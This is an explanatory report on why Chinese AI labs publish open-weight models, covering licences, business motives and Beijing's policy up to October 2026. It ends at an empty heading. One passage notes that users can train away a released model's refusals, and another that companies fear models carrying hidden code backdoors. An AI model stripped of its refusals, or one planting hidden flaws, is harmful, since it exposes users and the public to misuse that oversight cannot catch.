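# Yiqin Fu on why Chinese AI labs release open-weight models

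## Yiqin Fu and what an open-weight release is

Yiqin Fu is a political scientist and law student at Stanford University who has studied the governance of open-source AI and explains Chinese technology to English-language readers. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine what it does. Several leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, release open-weight models.

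Their best-known American rivals mostly sell access instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models proprietary, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Everyone but the developer uses these closed models through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets other software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. Meta, Google and Nvidia do publish some weights, but Takshashila ranks their open models behind the Chinese ones in coding and agentic work. In January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model called R1, people began to ask publicly why a company would give away something so expensive to make.

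### Fu's work and what she has published

Fu grew up in China and spent many of her formative years in the United States and Britain. She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then worked as a research associate at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. Her doctoral research at Stanford concerns the political economy of technological innovation, with statistical methodology as a second field. She was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, where she worked on American AI policy. Before that, she held fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and at AI Futures. According to Carnegie, during those fellowships she studied open-source governance and led policy workshops for technical specialists in Africa and Latin America.

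Fu has said little about Chinese AI, and no post, article or quotation by her on open weights has been found. Her English-language blog has seventeen posts on China from 2018 to 2023, on subjects ranging from United Nations votes to the clothing company Shein. One has AI in its title, "The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI", from 2023. It predates R1 by more than a year, so it cannot be about that release or the many that followed. She may have written more in Chinese, since she keeps a Chinese-language blog, contributes to the Chinese edition of the *Financial Times* and reposts only a selection in English. For now, the arguments about why Chinese labs publish their weights, and about how Beijing sees the practice, rest on other people's work.

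The press has also quoted her, including *The Economist* and *MIT Technology Review*, according to Carnegie. Her remark in *The Economist* was about Chinese AI and appeared on 13 May 2023 in *The Sino-American tech race*, an article about how good China could become at generative AI. Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post that reprints part of the article, gives its print heading as "Model Socialists". *The Economist* put China two or three years behind America in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots are built on, and blamed shortages of data, chips and expertise.

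Fu's remark appears in the part about data. Developers train foundation models on text from the open web, where 56% of sites are in English and 1.5% in Chinese. Fu pointed out, in the magazine's paraphrase, that Chinese people use the internet mainly through mobile super-apps such as WeChat and Weibo. Search engines do not index much of what people write in those apps, so that text is hard to collect for training. It is unclear from the wording whether Fu or the journalists drew that last conclusion. She had probably thought about the subject before chatbots made it popular, since a 2021 blog post of hers is titled "The Unintended Consequences of China Leapfrogging to Mobile Internet".

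Others were making similar complaints at the time. A commentary in ChinaTalk's *China's ChatGPT Fever* argued that Chinese platforms judge content by whether it kills time and brings in revenue, so good information in simplified Chinese has become hard to find. The newsletter's editor, Jordan Schneider, added that he doubted the quality of discussion in a language would determine how good its models are.

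That hunch has held up better than the complaint. *The Economist* noted that GPT-4 performed well in Chinese despite scarce Chinese training text, and that the search company Baidu had trained its own chatbot on a great deal of English. A lab in Beijing can train models on English web text just as a lab in California can. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that R1 had put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". Fu's observation about how people in China use the internet can be correct and still explain little about how good Chinese models would become.

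The article, published in *The Economist* in 2023, treated open models as something China would take from others. Researchers at Stanford had just used the weights of Meta's LLaMA model to build a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600, when training something like GPT-4 cost perhaps $100 million. The magazine reasoned that Chinese labs could do the same, and cited a venture capitalist who called open models a gift to the Communist Party. By the end of 2025 China was supplying open models to other countries. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that Chinese open-weight models are spreading widely around the world and that, after years of lagging behind, they seem to have caught up with their foreign counterparts or even pulled ahead.

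### What DeepSeek handed over with R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, posted R1 on 20 January 2025 on Hugging Face, the website where developers exchange models. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before answering. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and the chip designer Nvidia lost close to $600 billion of market value in a day. It is hard to say how much the free download contributed to the fall, because R1 was also very capable and cheap to use, which gave investors at least as much reason to worry.

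The release consisted mainly of very large files containing about 671 billion numbers. These cannot be used on their own, so DeepSeek also supplied a configuration file, which specifies how to arrange the numbers into the layers of a neural network, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments that the network processes. A user copies all the files, loads them onto suitable chips and starts sending requests. Engineers call this stage inference, as distinct from training, and it requires nothing further from DeepSeek.

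Running the model requires powerful hardware. DeepSeek stored most of the numbers at one byte each, so the full model takes up roughly 670 gigabytes. A common AI server of the time had eight Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the total of 640 gigabytes is slightly too little to hold it. Graham Webster (2026) includes this condition in his definition in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, where he writes that anyone "with access to the needed computing power" can use open weights.

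Most people who use a large open-weight model therefore rent it from a hosting company, which runs the published files on its own machines and charges for requests. This is much like using a closed model's API, except that many companies can offer the same model and the developer need not be one of them. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, one interviewee expected platforms such as Databricks to adopt Moonshot's Kimi K3 as soon as its weights were out. In his account, the release makes available computing capacity that other people have already paid for.

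DeepSeek also released six smaller models for users without a data centre. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that R1 had written, and trained small existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on them. The smallest has about 1.5 billion weights and runs on a laptop. It reasons in the same style as R1, though it is much weaker.

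OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their closed models, which a company can try to do by sending many requests through an API and keeping the answers. In Rest of World's *Can open-source beat OpenAI?*, an open-source advocate responded to that accusation by saying that "distillation" is a neutral term in research. That is correct as a description of the technique, as DeepSeek's six small models show, but the dispute is about whether the owner of the original model agreed to it.

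### What DeepSeek kept

DeepSeek described R1's training method in a paper but did not publish the training data or the full training code. The model attempts math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Publishing the method was generous by industry standards. The Hoover Institution counted five DeepSeek papers from 2024 and 2025, with 223 credited authors, and the advocate in the Rest of World interview said that many American research labs were adopting DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm as their default. The investor Kevin Xu, in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, called R1 probably the most open-source model on the market.

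Strictly speaking, however, R1 is not open-source. An open-source model in this sense comes with the code and the information about its data that an outsider would need to study and rebuild it. DeepSeek did not release enough for anyone to rebuild R1, and within days of the release engineers at Hugging Face had started a project to reconstruct the missing parts. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few capable models that meet the stricter standard. Journalists, companies and governments use "open source" for both kinds of model, and Stanford HAI cautions that openness in AI "can mean a lot of different things".

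The missing data has practical consequences for users. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, discussed an argument by Nathan Lambert, who works on OLMo, that far more companies than people realise refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek models because they come from China. Some refuse even to run the models on their own premises, although they know that weights alone cannot send data back to the developer. (DeepSeek's own app does send what users type to DeepSeek.) These companies worry that the model might have learned to write code with hidden security holes, or to favour Chinese official views in ways that are hard to notice. The suspicion may be unfounded for any given model, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the training data. Willison observed that Qwen 3 certainly has built-in opinions about Taiwan.

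### The licence, and why nobody can recall a release

People who download a model's files also need permission to use them, which a licence gives. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a text of fewer than 200 words that programmers have attached to software for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the licensed work without paying, provided they keep the copyright notice, and it offers no warranty. DeepSeek also expressly allowed others to distil R1. The Apache 2.0 licence, the other common choice, adds a grant of patent rights and a few duties, such as marking changed files. Both licences are called permissive because they allow commercial use and modification with few conditions.

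Some open-weight models have more restrictive licences. Meta wrote its own for Llama, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, written in the months after R1, contrasted Meta's corporate licence with the MIT or Apache terms on most of the best Chinese models. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists permissive licensing among the features of Chinese open models that researchers and policymakers should track.

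In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity used this permission to publish R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions that are politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek's original avoided such questions or gave the official line. DeepSeek had no say in Perplexity's changes and no legal ground for complaint.

DeepSeek also could not take R1 back. The Apache licence describes the rights it grants as perpetual and irrevocable; the MIT licence is less explicit but has no expiry date or withdrawal clause. The licence terms matter less than the number of copies, because once thousands of people have downloaded a file, deleting it from Hugging Face removes only one copy. The developer of a closed model can correct it overnight, cut off a customer who abuses it, or retire it, because every request passes through the developer's machines. A downloaded R1 runs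 on machines the user controls, so DeepSeek does not see the requests and cannot push an update. If DeepSeek had trained the model to refuse certain requests, a user could train that refusal away, much as Perplexity did with the political refusals. Webster mentions cyber attacks as one possible use of open weights.

A government has somewhat more control over a released model than its developer does. A model of R1's size needs powerful hardware, and the companies that own that hardware can be found and obey courts, so a state could stop most commercial hosting of such a model within its borders. It could not reach copies on private disks or in other countries, and the small distilled versions can run without a hosting company.

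A lab can still control its next model, which it may release under a stricter licence or not publish at all. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 Max on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1, and offered it only through its own services, while it continued to publish the weights of other Qwen models. A company decides whether to publish weights release by release. Publishing them under MIT terms is costly because, from the day the files go up, any hosting company with enough chips can sell the model in competition with the lab without paying it a fee.

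## What the labs gain by giving weights away

A lab that publishes its weights gives rival hosts a product to sell, so it presumably expects something in return. Company leaders disagree about the benefits. Alibaba's chairman talks about cloud sales, and DeepSeek's founder talks about earning respect and attracting recruits. Moonshot's founder once said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational.

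One comparison covers all of these views. A company gains from publishing its weights when the extra cloud sales, easier fundraising and better hiring are worth more than the API profit it loses to other hosts. The figures below, in millions of dollars of profit a year, are invented only to show how the comparison works.

| | Cloud company | Start-up with a strong model | Start-up with an obscure model |
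|---|---|---|---|
| API profit if the model stays closed | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| API profit lost to other hosts | −60 | −60 | −6 |
| Extra cloud profit | +70 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of easier fundraising | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| Value of better hiring | +15 | +15 | +10 |
| Net effect of publishing | +25 | −25 | +14 |

The cloud company gains more than it loses because it can rent servers to people who adopt the free model. The start-up with the strong model loses the same $60 million and has no servers to rent out, so it does better by keeping its weights closed. The obscure start-up should publish its weights, since it has few API sales to lose.

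Tiezhen Wang helped Asian labs publish their models on Hugging Face until recently. In Differentiated Understanding's *China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, he said that an obscure start-up whose model is not especially good has no chance if it competes on sales and marketing alone, but that people will at least remember it if it publishes the model. In a March 2024 interview quoted by the Takshashila Institution, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said of releasing open models that "it's the laggards who might do that". Moonshot had not yet released a large open model itself. If he was right, a lab should lose interest in openness as its models improve.

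### How much revenue a release costs

The developer probably loses less business to other hosts than it seems, because it starts first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, so nobody else could sell it for eleven days. Wang thinks the advantage lasts longer, because a lab has worked with its model for months before launch and has tuned its servers to run it cheaply. He estimates that outside hosts need about three months to catch up, and by then the lab has a new model.

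DeepSeek is the best test because it publishes its models under the MIT licence and has no large cloud business. In July 2026 a purported transcript of a meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated in China. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats it as genuine. In it, Liang says that business customers are DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs the model on its own machines, so ChinaTalk infers that these customers must be paying for the API. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more that summer.

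The daily revenue of $562,027 and profit margin of 545% that DeepSeek published in February 2025 are more famous but deserve less weight. DeepSeek calculated these theoretical figures by pricing all traffic, including the free app's, at R1's full rate, and said its real revenue was much lower. Still, a lab can clearly sell access to a model that anyone may download. It is unknown how much more DeepSeek would earn with closed models.

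Labs can also publish less. Wang mentions withholding the base model, the version before the final rounds of training, which companies want when they train on their own data. The lab can then sell that version or offer the training as a paid service. Moonshot and then MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, have tried licences that restrict commercial use. Wang expects the industry to settle on a standard compromise within a year or two.

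### Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to release open weights. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in June 2025 that open source "will drive demand for AI", and with it demand for training and inference. For example, a programmer might try a small Qwen model for free and build a product on it. As the product attracts users, it needs servers, which Alibaba Cloud rents out with Qwen already installed. Early in 2026 Tsai contrasted "pure-play model developers", who struggle to make money from open models, with companies that own everything from the data centre to the app. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes Alibaba as combining models, chips, cloud and applications.

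It is harder to show that the plan works. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled. Takshashila credits a significant part of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models. But Google Cloud's revenue also grew 34% in that quarter, and Google keeps its best models closed. Demand for AI computing was rising everywhere, and the published totals do not separate customers who came because of Qwen from those who would have come anyway.

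The plan also has an obvious weakness, because Qwen runs just as well on Amazon's servers and a company that already keeps its data there has little reason to move to Alibaba. Alibaba probably gains most in China and in the Asian markets where its cloud is established, while elsewhere its free models bring business to competitors.

### Customers who keep their data at home

Some companies will not send their data to a server in China, and a downloadable model lets them use Chinese AI without sending it there. At a conference covered by Fortune (2025), most members of a panel on AI in Asia preferred open models. Cynthia Siantar of Dyna.AI, which sells AI to financial firms, said that models used in regulated industries have to be auditable. Cassandra Goh, chief executive of the banking-software company Silverlake, objected that when an open model fails, there may be nobody to call for help.

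Chinese companies have similar worries about each other. *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* describes employees whose managers forbid them to put corporate data on any AI cloud platform, Chinese or American. Large companies steer their staff towards in-house models even when people widely consider them worse, as at Meituan. Open weights appeal to such firms because they can run the models themselves and keep their data in-house.

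The users get most of the benefit, since they pay DeepSeek nothing. DeepSeek gains only if some of these firms later buy API access, as some apparently did after the rush to install R1 in early 2025. Willison reported that some companies abroad refuse to use Chinese models even on their own premises, so free weights don't win them over.

### Running short of chips

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese labs can buy, and some observers think the labs publish weights so that others will run the models for them. Training uses a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, while inference needs chips in proportion to the number of users for as long as people use the model. Takshashila estimates that a mass-market AI product needs ten to a hundred times as many chips for inference as for training. So a lab may have enough chips to build a popular model but too few to serve it.

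A lab that lacks the computing power to serve all its customers loses little revenue by releasing a model, since it earns nothing from the customers it turns away. If those customers use K3 or GLM through an American host, the model at least stays in use. There is some evidence that the shortage is real. Wang said that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised its prices because demand for its GLM models had outrun its computing power. In 2024 Liang told an interviewer that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

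Takshashila rejects the chip-shortage explanation. It points to idle inference capacity at Chinese cloud providers and notes that older chips can handle ordinary requests. It blames DeepSeek's January 2025 freeze on new registrations on poor planning for a sudden rush. Its main argument is that Alibaba has more chips than any other Chinese lab yet publishes the most, and that Meta published Llama without facing export controls.

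The Alibaba comparison rules out a chip shortage as Alibaba's reason for releasing weights, but it is little evidence about Moonshot or Z.ai. Alibaba is also not typical of companies with plenty of computing power, since Tencent and Baidu run large clouds too but sell their flagship models only as closed services. The claim of idle capacity is doubtful as well, because Takshashila reports in the same passage that cloud providers were under pressure to raise their rates, which would be unusual if they had capacity to spare.

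A chip shortage makes it cheaper for a lab to release a model's weights, but it cannot be the whole reason for publishing them, because it also makes keeping the model closed more attractive. A lab that is short of chips wants to earn as much as possible from each one, and it can charge more if nobody else sells the model. If Z.ai raised the price of an open GLM model too far, customers would leave for another host.

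### Recruits and reputation

Liang gave his fullest public explanation in July 2024, in a Chinese interview that ChinaTalk translated. DeepSeek had just published a design called multi-head latent attention, which cut one of the main memory demands of running a model to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The interviewer asked what would stop others from copying it. Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that learned by doing the work. He said the company lost nothing by publishing. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that it earned DeepSeek respect and helped attract people. He also said he would not close his models later, as OpenAI had.

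Liang could easily say that publishing cost nothing, because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything and he priced the API just above cost. By 2026, business customers had become DeepSeek's main source of revenue and outside investors had bought shares. According to a translated Chinese article in Sinocism (2026), the new funding broke Liang's rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". Rival hosts now take sales that DeepSeek's shareholders would like to have, but DeepSeek has so far kept publishing.

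Wang explains that engineers care so much about open releases because a result in computer science counts for more when others can check it, and they can check a model only if they can run it. An academic who joins a secretive company may earn ten times as much, but after five years without publications has no record to take back to a university. By contrast, it is widely known who worked on DeepSeek's models. Wang says that some Chinese companies keep their best models private and release others mainly as a perk for their researchers.

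Public credit should matter most to people who are not yet known. Liang said the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students, with nobody recruited back from abroad. But Sun (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, cites a report that DeepSeek paid more than ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and says DeepSeek let employees choose their own projects and gave them ample computing power. Many of them would probably have joined a closed lab on those terms. Public credit also helps competitors identify people to poach.

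Wang's host, Grace Shao, raised a different problem, citing a Google DeepMind researcher who had argued that people trained in academia polish the part that carries their name and take too little responsibility for the whole model. Wang responded by saying more about careers and did not address the argument. He also spent years persuading labs to publish, so he is hardly neutral.

Reputation brings customers as well as recruits. Wang said Moonshot used to spend tens of millions of yuan a year on advertising, but the users this attracted soon left because its chatbot seemed no different from the others. He thinks the best advertisement is now the top score for an open model on a well-known benchmark, so the advertising money can go into training. By August 2025 Yang had come to a similar view, saying that publishing did not improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers. He gave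 the example of a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of Kimi K2.

Chinese labs also save money by reading each other's work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has an architecture much like DeepSeek's, and Z.ai cut the cost of running GLM-5.1 by adopting DeepSeek's designs. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, compares the arrangement to a study group. Chinese AI as a whole gains from this openness, but that doesn't explain why any one lab contributes. Z.ai could use DeepSeek's designs without releasing its own next model, and it did keep one model private in the spring of 2026.

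### The closures of spring 2026 and the summer releases

Around the start of April, at about the same time as GLM-5-Turbo, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni as services on its own cloud, without weights. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the change to the teams' need to make money. American labs could draw on far more capital. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. In ChinaTalk's view, small open models help a company win customers abroad but cannot pay for the largest data centres.

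Z.ai's decision fits the middle column of the invented example. It had a coding model that people would pay for, more demand than it could serve and no large cloud business to benefit from a free release. Alibaba's decision is harder to explain, because if free models bring in enough cloud business to cover the lost API sales, it should have published these two models as well. It evidently thought it would earn more by making customers come to Alibaba Cloud to use these two, and kept giving away other Qwen models to attract them.

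That summer Alibaba did the opposite and published the weights of a flagship model from its Max tier, which it had kept closed when it launched Qwen 2.5 Max in January 2025. The model was probably Qwen 3.8-Max, which Yicai Global's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* (2026) lists among the season's releases. Tsai's cloud argument would justify the decision but doesn't explain its timing, since it applied equally in April. The competition had changed since then. Moonshot had released K3, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, and Meta had promised the weights of its own flagship, as Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reported. A closed Qwen Max would have had to compete with free models of similar quality, so its API was worth less to protect, and developers who moved to Kimi might not have come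 back.

Neither change supports the chip shortage as the main motive, since the controls were in force throughout. Recruiting doesn't explain the timing either, because engineers wanted public credit as much in April as in August. Revenue explains the closures well. Fear of losing developers to rivals best explains the summer release, and cloud sales explain how Alibaba could afford it. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* and a column in the Taipei Times (2026) both predicted that Chinese labs would mix open and closed models, as Alibaba already does.

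### Takshashila's five explanations

Takshashila lists five reasons for the releases: Chinese models are cheap to train, openness brings China prestige, free models undercut American labs' prices, China can absorb the cost, and free models create demand for Chinese infrastructure.

The infrastructure explanation has the best direct evidence, because Tsai has given it as Alibaba's reason. Takshashila extends it to suggest that free models could raise demand for Chinese solar panels and power equipment. No lab would earn money from those sales, and Takshashila quotes no executive who mentions them.

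There is also direct evidence that prestige is a motive, though mostly personal prestige. Before R1 made him famous, Liang said that Chinese companies should contribute to technology instead of living off other people's inventions. Takshashila itself finds no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, which is a separate question from what Beijing made of the success afterwards.

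Takshashila cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1. That covers only the last stage, which turned an existing model into one that reasons, and leaves out the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training that earlier model. Takshashila itself estimates the cost of a frontier open model in 2026 at around $200 million. Even if training were cheap, that would not explain why a lab gives its weights away, because a company can also sell a product that cost little to make.

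Good free models put pressure on what OpenAI can charge, but the idea that labs release them to wreck American prices is inferred from that effect. Yang spoke of finding customers, and Lee said that Chinese companies share because they "cannot win on a closed-source basis", which sounds more like weakness than attack. Fortune (2026) similarly attributes the choice to tighter capital, fewer advanced chips and a smaller pool of profits in China.

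The claim that China can absorb the cost is the weakest of the five. Takshashila lists large state funds for semiconductors and local vouchers that pay 20% to 50% of the cloud bill for training. Little of the chip money reaches the labs that build the models. When DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2026, the national AI fund put in 1 billion, or 2%, and Liang supplied 20 billion himself. Alibaba and Z.ai have also closed models to earn revenue, which they would not have needed to do if cheap capital covered their costs.

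Takshashila calls the strategy "overdetermined", meaning that it has more reasons behind it than it needs, and concludes that it should last. But the reasons differ by company. Moonshot does not benefit from Alibaba's cloud revenue, and Alibaba does not share Liang's indifference to profit. Each lab has perhaps one or two strong reasons to publish its weights, and it can reconsider them with every new model.

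## How the Chinese government treats open releases

Nothing by Fu on official attitudes has been found either. Other writers disagree about whether the state causes the releases, rewards them after they succeed, or merely allows them. The evidence that it caused them is weak. Companies began publishing models for their own reasons, and Beijing began supporting the practice after it had worked. Officials could stop a release, but they have let the major ones go ahead.

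### From a blocked website to a national plan

Kevin Xu, who once led international expansion at GitHub, the American code-sharing website, tells the early history in Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source*. Chinese censors temporarily blocked GitHub in 2013, and a large cyberattack hit it in 2015. Chinese developers protested that they could not work without the site, and it stayed reachable. "Made in China 2025", the industrial plan of May 2015, did not mention open source. By then Alibaba had spent five years replacing IBM, Oracle and EMC products, partly with open-source software, because those products cost too much and could not keep up with its growth.

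In Xu's account, American sanctions made open source a matter of national survival. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei, which lost access to Google's version of Android and to American chips. Huawei responded by publishing the code of its own operating systems and databases, and in 2020 it helped start the OpenAtom Foundation, China's first home-grown open-source foundation with government backing. A year later the industry ministry used the term "open source" 27 times in a planning document for the 14th five-year plan and set a target of two or three open-source communities with "global influence" by 2025.

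The ministry had less success when it tried to direct the work. In August 2020 it chose Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, as its preferred platform. Companies kept a duplicate of each project on Gitee, but most of the activity stayed on GitHub. Xu concludes that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community". He has worked for GitHub and for one of the Chinese start-ups in his story, so he may favor crediting developers. Official interest also began before 2021, since the slogan "open source and openness" comes from the national AI plan of 2017. But that plan predates large language models, and the slogan then referred to sharing research and tools in general.

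After R1, government support again followed company releases. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, argued in 2025 that AI had probably been a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success, and that companies had chosen openness to catch up with American rivals. In March 2025, two months after R1, the state planning agency said it wanted to develop a system of open-source models. In July, the government approved its "AI+" plan, which also favours open models. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly reported Chinese industry observers as saying that DeepSeek's success had reinforced official enthusiasm for open source.

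The state may have had more influence on later releases. Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech on 17 July 2026, and two days later Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen 3.8, probably because of the speech, according to The Strategist. But K3 had come out the day before the speech, so the timing doesn't show whether Alibaba was responding to political or commercial pressure. ByteDance, one of China's largest AI companies, was still keeping its Doubao models closed in August, so if Xi's speech was an order, ByteDance had not followed it.

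### What Beijing gains

Open weights help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's lead rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run models on its chips. A rival chipmaker can use an open model's files to adapt its own software until the model runs well, but it can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives it access. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Liang told investors that Chinese products were quickly reducing CUDA's advantage, although it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

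In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo describes the results he saw at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and others showed clusters of chips labelled as tested or "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. For now this helps Chinese chips mainly with inference. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in the same collection that labs still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

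Jamestown also describes a security benefit. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave these users dependent on its owner. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to hold the weights, but not why officials are content for labs to publish them on Hugging Face, since a lab could give them to those institutions privately.

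The foreign benefits do require publication. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Jamestown, argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit*, a Chinese analyst makes a more practical proposal to export products with Chinese open-source standards already built in, so that adoption sets the standards in place of a committee. These are scholars' ambitions, whereas the government's own AI+ plan refers only to helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities.

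### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi's speech on 17 July was his first keynote in the nine years of the World AI Conference. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The *Wall Street Journal* and others took this as an endorsement of open-weight models. The Strategist objected that the slogan also covers data sets, research and developer tools, and that the state news agency Xinhua had applied it to chip designs in March. Xi could therefore keep his promise even if China's best model stayed closed.

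Webster notes that openness was only one of Xi's four themes. Another was security and controllability, and the speech ended with a call to guard against loss of control over AI. He concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Jordan Schneider compared the speech to the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, which presented China as open for business. Within weeks of the Davos speech, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system.

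On 16 July, the day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Graylin lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos among the reported members and notes that no major Western democracy joined. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Jamestown compares the organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans.

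The comparison is imperfect, because a bank can refuse a loan, while anyone can download Qwen. Membership can bring training, computing power and a say over standards, but countries don't need it to get model files that are already public. The largest models are also of little use to a country without big data centres. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, about four times as many as R1. A ministry in Laos would probably get more from a few training places and a small Qwen model than from K3.

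### Proposals for tiers and reports of restrictions

The AI rules China has adopted mostly concern content. Since 2023, it has required providers of generative AI services to keep politically sensitive and other prohibited material out of their models' output. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk doubts that regulators test models for the ability to mount cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. His colleague Irene Zhang replied that the internet regulator is probably in close contact with the labs and knows more than the formal procedure requires.

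In August 2026 Jamestown reported that Beijing was converging on "tiered governance" of open-weight models. The clearest example in the report is a proposal that Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, presented in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Under his proposal, developers of basic, general-purpose technology could publish after filing details with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Developers normally would not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would share it only within a controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

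No ministry had adopted either proposal, and Jamestown itself calls the idea a conversation among legal scholars and in party media. The best sign of official interest came in late July, when Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning to a general audience.

Reuters also reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. But lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their weights, and that Alibaba's closed models were a business decision. Graylin suggested that the labs might not have heard about the restriction yet, that officials might disagree among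 themselves, or that the restriction might be narrower than a general closure. The first explanation is unlikely for Alibaba and Z.ai, since both were reportedly at the meetings.

### The export rules of October 2026

The government's next step was indeed narrower. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40, 23 concern AI. The draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exporting technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3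 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The draft covers models containing restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but it exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is almost the reverse of what the July reports had suggested. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through its developer's servers, but a lab might need a licence to give them the weights. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, so the burden may be light, but the draft still gives labs a small extra reason to keep their models closed.

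The draft also exempts technology that is already public. The government would therefore have to act before a lab uploads a model.

The ministry took comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November but required companies to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could carry on commercialising "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public at about the same time.

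The two companies had registered within six days of the announcement, which left officials little time to test a model for dangerous abilities, although some headlines called this clearance or approval. The early evidence suggests that the government wants to know what is leaving the country and has not yet tried to stop it. It is still unknown how the government would treat a model that alarmed it.

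### Whether a dangerous model would end official support

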